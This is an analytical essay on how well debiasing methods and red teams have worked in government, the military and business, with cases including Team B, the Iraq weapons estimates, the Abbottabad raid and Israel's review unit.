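Most of the remedies for bias try to change how people think. An alternative, which researchers call choice architecture, is to change the setting so that people are likely to choose well without extra effort. For example, a company might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias, from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Of these experiments, 32 tried to change how people think, 62 changed the setting and 6 did both.

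None of the 100 experiments compared changing the judge with changing the setting, so there is no direct evidence on which works better for a given decision. Only two of the 100 studied groups, although groups make most of the large decisions in organisations. This is partly because the review included only experiments whose results the reviewers could assess by standards of rational decision-making, which excluded most research on devil's advocates in groups.

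Experiments on changing the setting were larger and more realistic than those on changing the judge. They averaged 2,254 participants, though a few very large studies raise that figure, and 35% took place in the field. The experiments on changing the judge averaged 232 participants and were mostly done in laboratories. With 232 people in two equal groups, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.37 standard deviations or more. Swaryandini and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.26 for bias training, so a typical experiment could easily miss it.

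In one experiment on the decision setting, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman asked people to assess job candidates either one at a time or side by side. Seeing the candidates together reduced gender bias, because people concentrated on each candidate's performance. This change is easy to make, and a board could copy it by always comparing a proposed acquisition with two or three others. Unlike most changes to the setting, it doesn't require the organiser to know beforehand which candidate is best.

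Changing the setting of a decision usually requires the organiser to know which choice is better. Somebody has to decide that saving more is better before making it the default, and nobody can set a default for whether to buy a particular company. Fasolo and colleagues therefore suggest trying to change how the judge thinks in the early stages of a decision, when the best option is unknown, and in complex or uncertain cases. They recommend changing the setting for stable, routine decisions with a clear best answer. They offer this as a proposal for researchers to test, since it rests on the kinds of decision that researchers have chosen to study with each approach.

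ACH and the Mediating Assessments Protocol both rearrange the information and require people to think hard about it, so they don't fit neatly into either category. Combining training with changes to how a choice is presented doesn't always work. Fasolo and colleagues describe one experiment in which training succeeded when combined with a clearer display of information, and another in which it failed when combined with a change to how the choice was organised. A fair test of a protocol would give one set of groups the full procedure, a second set the same information in the same layout but with no required steps, and a third set neither the steps nor the layout. Without the second set, researchers couldn't tell whether a success came from the layout alone.

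## The record of red teams in government, the military and business

A red team brings in other people to challenge those responsible for a decision, whereas a fixed protocol changes how the decision-makers themselves work. Armies and intelligence agencies have used red teams for decades but have hardly tested them. No published experiment appears to have compared the quality of decisions at headquarters that were assigned a red team and headquarters that were not. Most of the evidence comes from practitioners' advice and a few famous cases.

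### What researchers have tested

The University at Albany's *The Center for Advanced Red Teaming* lists researchers' ratings of how much evidence supports the field's recommended practices. No practice is in the top category. The only one in the next category is avoiding groupthink, and the researchers found little direct evidence of its effect even on red teams. Practitioners agree that a red team must be independent and have its leaders' support, but the researchers found only anecdotal evidence for either.

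That agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the sources that stress support from leaders cite the same document, the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board, which advises the US defence secretary, based its conclusions on its members' experience and a review of existing programmes. It called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

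Some military experiments have included a red team, but only as a tool for testing something else. In 1999 and 2000, John Sandoz led a red team that played the enemy in a US experiment on how to find and attack mobile missiles. Albany researchers had 178 novices and experts plan attacks on aviation security, then compared the results with historical cases and mathematical models. The two groups planned in similar ways. This exercise tested whether people can imitate an attacker, not whether listening to them improves a decision-maker's choices.

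The closest thing to a field test is *Alternative Thinking Team* (Houghton and Amey, 2018), from Britain's defence laboratory. It describes a small group that offered a military headquarters rival explanations of events during two annual exercises. Observers found the group's challenge useful but worried that its ideas were not surprising enough. The exercises had no comparison headquarters without such a group, and Houghton and Amey conclude that the group's value still has to be demonstrated.

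### How a red team works

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War, when, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Military staffs now usually call a group that plays the enemy a red cell. A red team in the newer sense examines its own side's plans and assumptions.

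The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes how to run a red team. A sponsor, usually someone with authority over the plan, sets the question and must be prepared to act on the answer. The team should ideally have about six members, because smaller groups lack variety and people contribute less in larger ones. Some members should know the subject well, and others should be good analytical thinkers who don't know it well. The team reports in writing, in a briefing or both.

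Much of the work is breaking a plan into pieces that people can check. In an assumptions review, for example, the team searches a plan for stated assumptions and for phrases such as "typically" or "experience has shown", which often hide unstated ones. For each assumption, members ask what evidence supports it, whether it was true only in the past, and what happens to the plan if it is false. They then label it supported, caveated or unsupported, and the planners have to rethink the unsupported ones.

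The Ministry also warns that planners may resent the team, that leaders may use it for a "hatchet job" on a plan they dislike, and that setting it up takes time and people. Largely for the last reason, the 2021 edition moves away from separate teams and towards a "red team mindset", in which planners apply quick versions of the techniques to their own work. This takes less time and fewer people, but it gives up the advantage the Ministry lists first, that outsiders have no stake in the plan. It also relies on people criticising their own judgement, which had modest effects in the experiments on individuals.

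The Ministry justifies the techniques as remedies for cognitive biases and pairs each of ten problems with one technique, such as overconfidence with devil's advocacy. The Ministry also gives a worked example of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, although the 2019 experiment with British analysts had found no clear benefit. Kardos and Dexter (2017), in *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, take a similar approach for the Australian defence department, starting from Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics. Research on biases suggests that some remedy is needed, but it doesn't show that these techniques work.

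### Independence, access and timing

The Defense Science Board described the main difficulty as a trade-off between independence and interaction. A team that works closely with the planners may start to look for what the sponsor wants to hear, while one that works apart from them may misunderstand the plan or raise objections nobody has time to consider. The board's members added that they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams.

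*MEF and MEB Red Teams* (Rega, 2013) lists three conditions for a red team in a US Marine Corps headquarters. The staff must have a routine way of using the team's work, and the team must deal regularly with other staff sections and be independent enough to avoid capture by the bureaucracy. Rega, a major who had spent three years on red teams, wrote that he and his colleagues had learned mostly by trial and error because the Marines had no agreed standards.

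People disagree about whether the team also needs direct access to the commander. The Defense Science Board wanted "top cover", so that the team could raise unwelcome issues and get a serious hearing. Rega argues that the team should give its advice at the lowest level possible, and that the commander needs to hear it only if other routes have failed. Yet in one of Rega's own examples, a 15-person cell in a Marine aircraft wing in Iraq in 2004 and 2005 briefed its commander daily and listed access to him among the keys to its success. The commander, James Amos, later led the Marine Corps and ordered its large formations to set up similar teams. Rega judged the cell successful because its work influenced how the organisation saw its problems, but that influence doesn't show that the organisation saw them more accurately.

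In the 2016 British exercise, the team joined after the planning was done and could not get ahead of the staff's thinking. In 2017 it took part from the start, but its main facilitator spent so much time with the commander's group that the other members struggled to develop ideas. Houghton and Amey recommend giving such a team its own room so that it doesn't absorb the assumptions of the people it is meant to challenge.

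The Defense Science Board found that organisations often called in a red team only after spending heavily on a plan. It also warned that harsh criticism at the very start could kill a promising idea.

### Pentagon programmes

The board's review covers several long-running efforts, and they differ greatly in how much they changed.

| Programme | What the red team did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
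| Navy missile submarines, from the early 1970s | Looked for ways an enemy could find or threaten the submarines | The Navy kept it going for decades and also used its findings in its own anti-submarine work |
| Missile defence, hands-on programme | Small groups of recent engineering graduates, without secret information, built devices to defeat the defences | Several devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the programme had much impact |
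| Missile threat commission, 1998 | Re-examined the intelligence agencies' data and saw more ways for adversaries to obtain missiles | It affected the management of missile defence more than any other outside review |
| Millennium Challenge exercise, 2002 | Played the enemy | The organisers orchestrated events, which prevented free play |

The submarine programme had stable funding, full access to technical details, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine management. It also dealt with physical questions, an advantage that few red teams share. Engineers can work out or test whether a sensor could detect a submarine, but nobody can test in advance how a foreign government will react to an invasion.

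The young engineers had the same advantage, and their working devices proved them right, but that was apparently not enough to change the programme. The 1998 commission had more influence, though its argument was harder to test. It warned that some hostile states could threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to, and that Washington might not notice the decision. This forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nobody knows when the five years began. By the time the board praised the commission's work, its chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was running the Pentagon.

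### Team B and Soviet forces, 1976

The best-known American red team, Team B, dealt with a similar question. In the mid-1970s a panel of outside advisers to the president thought that the official intelligence estimates underrated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted a rival assessment by outsiders, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, allowed it. In 1976 Team B's groups of outside experts analysed the same data as the agency's own analysts. The most prominent group, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the analysts were too optimistic about what the Soviet leaders wanted.

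Most later judgements of Team B's accuracy are harsh. According to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*, the scholar and former intelligence official Raymond Garthoff reviewed the declassified records and found that virtually all of the team's criticisms had been wrong. The team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that.

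The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) takes a favourable view of the team, emphasising its objections to rivalry between agencies and to studying each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. It argues that some of these faults persist in American assessments. The team's criticisms may well be fair, but they would not justify replacing the agency's forecasts with worse ones.

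The design of the B Team exercise made an alarming answer likely. The CIA's internal draft memo *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* describes the exercise's purpose as finding out whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet aims. Because the data were so ambiguous, a capable team could probably make that case whether or not the view was true, so the fact that one did was weak evidence of a greater threat. Nobody set up a third team to see whether the same data could support a less threatening view.

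Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers by the end of 1976, and opponents of arms control used them in the public debate. The Wilson Center notes that historians usually present the exercise as an example of politicised intelligence, although officials had been arguing about how to reform the estimates since 1960. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* criticised the procedure but did not judge which side's estimates were correct. That choice was reasonable in 1978, when nobody could yet check the forecasts for the 1980s, but it meant that the official review could not establish whether the experiment had improved the estimates.

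### Iraq and the law on alternative analysis

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. No formal red team had challenged the whole case, but genuine dissenters had challenged important parts of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for a nuclear weapons programme convincing. The Energy Department's experts doubted the CIA's view that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Both were right, and the agencies' estimate recorded their objections, but its main conclusion did not change.

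In December 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law, partly in response to the September 11 attacks. It required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out, "as appropriate", alternative analysis, which the law equated with red-team analysis. In its 2005 report, the presidential commission on the Iraq intelligence failure supported formal contrarian analysis but warned against relying on specialist red-team offices. It wanted all analysts to make a habit of independent analysis.

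Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes a later rule, revised in 2015, that requires intelligence analysts to state their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and explain why they rejected them. The rule changed what analysts write, but it is not known whether it made their estimates more accurate, because no public comparison of accuracy before and after seems to exist. A requirement to list alternatives might not have changed the conclusion in 2002, since the dissent was already in the document.

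### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had identified him there. Peter Bergen, Mark Bowden and other journalists who later interviewed the participants report that officials gave President Obama very different probabilities that he was there. A leading CIA analyst put the probability as high as 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said about 60%, and remarked that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Shortly before the decision, a small red team with no previous role in the case reviewed the evidence, and its lowest estimate was about 40%.

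Everyone had essentially the same intelligence, so their estimates differed because they weighed it differently. Analysts who had tracked bin Laden for years were more confident than those who remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Obama said afterwards that he had treated the odds as 50-50.

Whether the spread should have affected the decision depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that bin Laden was there, G the gain from a raid if he was, and L the loss if he was not. Ignoring other options, a raid is worthwhile when:

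pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If the gain from success was twice the loss from failure, the threshold was 1/3, and even the red team's lowest estimate, 40%, favoured going ahead. If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold was 50%, and that estimate would have counted against the raid. A second opinion can change such a choice only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the first. The head of the counterterrorism centre that organised the review reportedly told Obama that even 40% was far better than any chance in the previous ten years, which suggests that he thought the threshold was below 40%.

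Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. This doesn't prove that the person who said 95% had judged the evidence best, because events with a 40% probability happen quite often and one outcome isn't enough to tell whether someone's probabilities are well calibrated. The red team seems to have assured the president that outsiders had checked the case, but not to have changed his decision.

### Israel's review unit, 1973 and 2023

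Before the war of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could counter the Israeli air force. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant, wrote in the days before the attack that an Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass the warning on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October and took Israel by surprise.

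Afterwards the army set up a small unit to challenge the prevailing assessment. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The film *World War Z* made the idea famous as the "tenth man", who has to disagree if the other nine agree. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that the film's version is partly fictional.

The unit did not prevent a second surprise, Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. Israeli commanders had long assumed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war, as the army's inquiry acknowledged in 2025. Nothing the unit wrote that year overturned this assumption. *The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. The best-documented warning came instead from an analyst in the army's signals-intelligence unit, who warned in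 July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

In both years, someone who worked directly with the evidence wrote an accurate warning and believed it, and a superior stopped it or played it down. An official devil's advocate can't easily replace such a person. Having an official advocate may even lead senior officers to think somebody has already considered the opposite view.

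The warnings that mattered are much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. In the spring of 1973 some Israeli leaders expected war and put forces on alert, at considerable cost, while the head of military intelligence said that war was unlikely. He was right, which made his reassurance in October more persuasive. An agency that acted on every alarming memo would respond to many false alarms, and the published accounts of both wars give little information about how many other warnings were wrong.

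### Challenges to plans for Afghanistan and Syria

Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team questioned both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

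The planners acknowledged the alternatives but did little with them. According to Gerber, nobody had a clear process for writing a formal contingency plan without an order, planners had no incentive to make a complicated job harder, and no rule required them to tell the decision-makers. Gerber wants commands to adopt the intelligence agencies' approach, so that commanders hear the red team's findings and planners record why they rejected them.

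These are the clearest cases of a red team being right, but both come from a former member and were chosen after the results were known. A team that objected to every assumption in every plan would also have been right about Afghanistan and Syria. Judging the team's skill would require a list of everything it challenged, including the assumptions that proved correct.

The US military later scaled back such teams. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports that the Army stopped funding its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. In September 2024 the Army listed only 235 red-team positions across its active and reserve forces. Gerber attributes the decline to short deadlines, scarce resources and dislike of being challenged. Commanders may also have found the teams unhelpful, and neither writer has data to rule that out.

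### What users say, and the business survey

In a 2016 assessment for the US intelligence community, RAND researchers found that agencies had made little effort to measure whether structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy and red-team analysis, improved their work. In a small pilot review, reports that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes than other reports. However, analysts may choose the techniques for questions that already have many possible outcomes, and covering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate. The researchers called for more controlled experiments.

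Stephen Coulthart, also affiliated with the Albany centre, reviewed existing research on a dozen core techniques and found that those based on conflict seemed to reduce confirmation bias. Much of that research was done in laboratories, so his review supports the experiments on dissent but adds little about standing red teams.

Users often view red-team exercises favourably. At one Albany wargame, more than 93% of attendees thought the exercise was useful. But people can find an exercise useful without making better decisions afterwards.

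In business, the most quoted evidence is a 2010 article by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in *McKinsey Quarterly*. They surveyed executives about 1,048 major decisions, such as acquisitions and investments in new products. The executives reported how well the decisions had turned out and how far they had used 17 practices. Some practices concerned the amount of analysis and others the decision process, including whether people had discussed views that contradicted the senior leader's. Lovallo and Sibony concluded that process mattered more than analysis "by a factor of six".

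That figure comes from dividing up the differences in results that their statistical model could explain. Process accounted for 53% of them, analysis for 8%, and features of the company and industry for the rest. These shares add up to 100% however little the model explains overall. If it explained a fifth of all the differences in results between decisions, for example, process would account for about 11% of the total (0.53 × 0.2). Another comparison in the same article shows a much narrower gap. Companies in the top quarter for process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter, and the equivalent difference for analysis was 5.3 points.

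The survey's greater weakness is that the same people described both the process and the result, after the fact. Executives whose acquisition succeeded may remember an open debate, and those whose acquisition failed may remember that nobody listened. This would produce a correlation even if debate had no effect. Successful companies may also have more time for debate. Sibony was a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, which published the article and advises companies on decisions, so the authors had some interest in the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the survey is weak evidence that dissent causes better results. It also covers dissent in ordinary meetings, not red teams.

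In his 2009 letter to shareholders, Warren Buffett suggested that boards considering an acquisition paid for in shares should hire a second adviser to argue against it, who would earn a fee only if the deal did not go through. This would offset the first adviser's interest in closing the deal and give the second a good reason to search hard for problems. But the experiments with partisan advocates showed that two committed sides can make a one-sided case look evenly balanced.

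### Why cases mislead

Writers on red teams often choose cases by their outcome. Longbine (2008), in *Red Teaming*, contrasts the successes of famous commanders, such as William Slim in Burma and T. E. Lawrence, with modern military failures. Oren credits red-team thinking with the deception before the Normandy landings, in which the Allies persuaded Germany that a fictitious army would land near Calais. The officers involved thought carefully about how the Germans saw them, but if any commander who understood the enemy counts as an example of red teaming, many successful operations will qualify whether or not a separate team helps.

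Suppose 100 operations are run, half of them with a red team, and 60% of each half succeed. This gives 30 successes with a red team and 20 failures without one. If an author picks three cases from each of these groups because they make better stories than the rest, red teams will match success perfectly, although they made no difference. The author would see this by also counting the 20 failures with a red team and the 30 successes without one.

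Hindsight also affects how people describe a failure, because once they know that a plan went wrong, they can nearly always find an assumption that a critic should have attacked. The UK Ministry of Defence argues strongly that red teaming could have improved the analysis before the Iraq war, citing the faults that the official British inquiry found. But in 2002 a red team would not have known which assumption was false. It might have concentrated on whether Iraq was hiding even more weapons than the agencies believed, as Team B had done with the Soviet Union.

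Accounts by practitioners have a similar problem, because former members remember the warnings that came true and sponsors have reason to remember the teams they paid for as useful. Micah Zenko's 2015 book *Red Team* draws on many such accounts, and a reviewer for NDU Press (2017) found his case for the method strong. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in its review that there seems to be no accepted measure of a red team's impact, and that teams struggle to say how much money or staff time they have saved.

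A red team's successes may be invisible. If it persuades a commander to cancel a bad operation, nobody sees the disaster that would have followed, and the commander may later wonder whether the operation would have worked. If the commander ignores the warning and the operation fails, the red team gets credit for being right. The best-known correct warnings are therefore mostly ones that did not change the decision, so famous cases may make red teams look better at spotting errors than they are, and worse at getting anyone to act.
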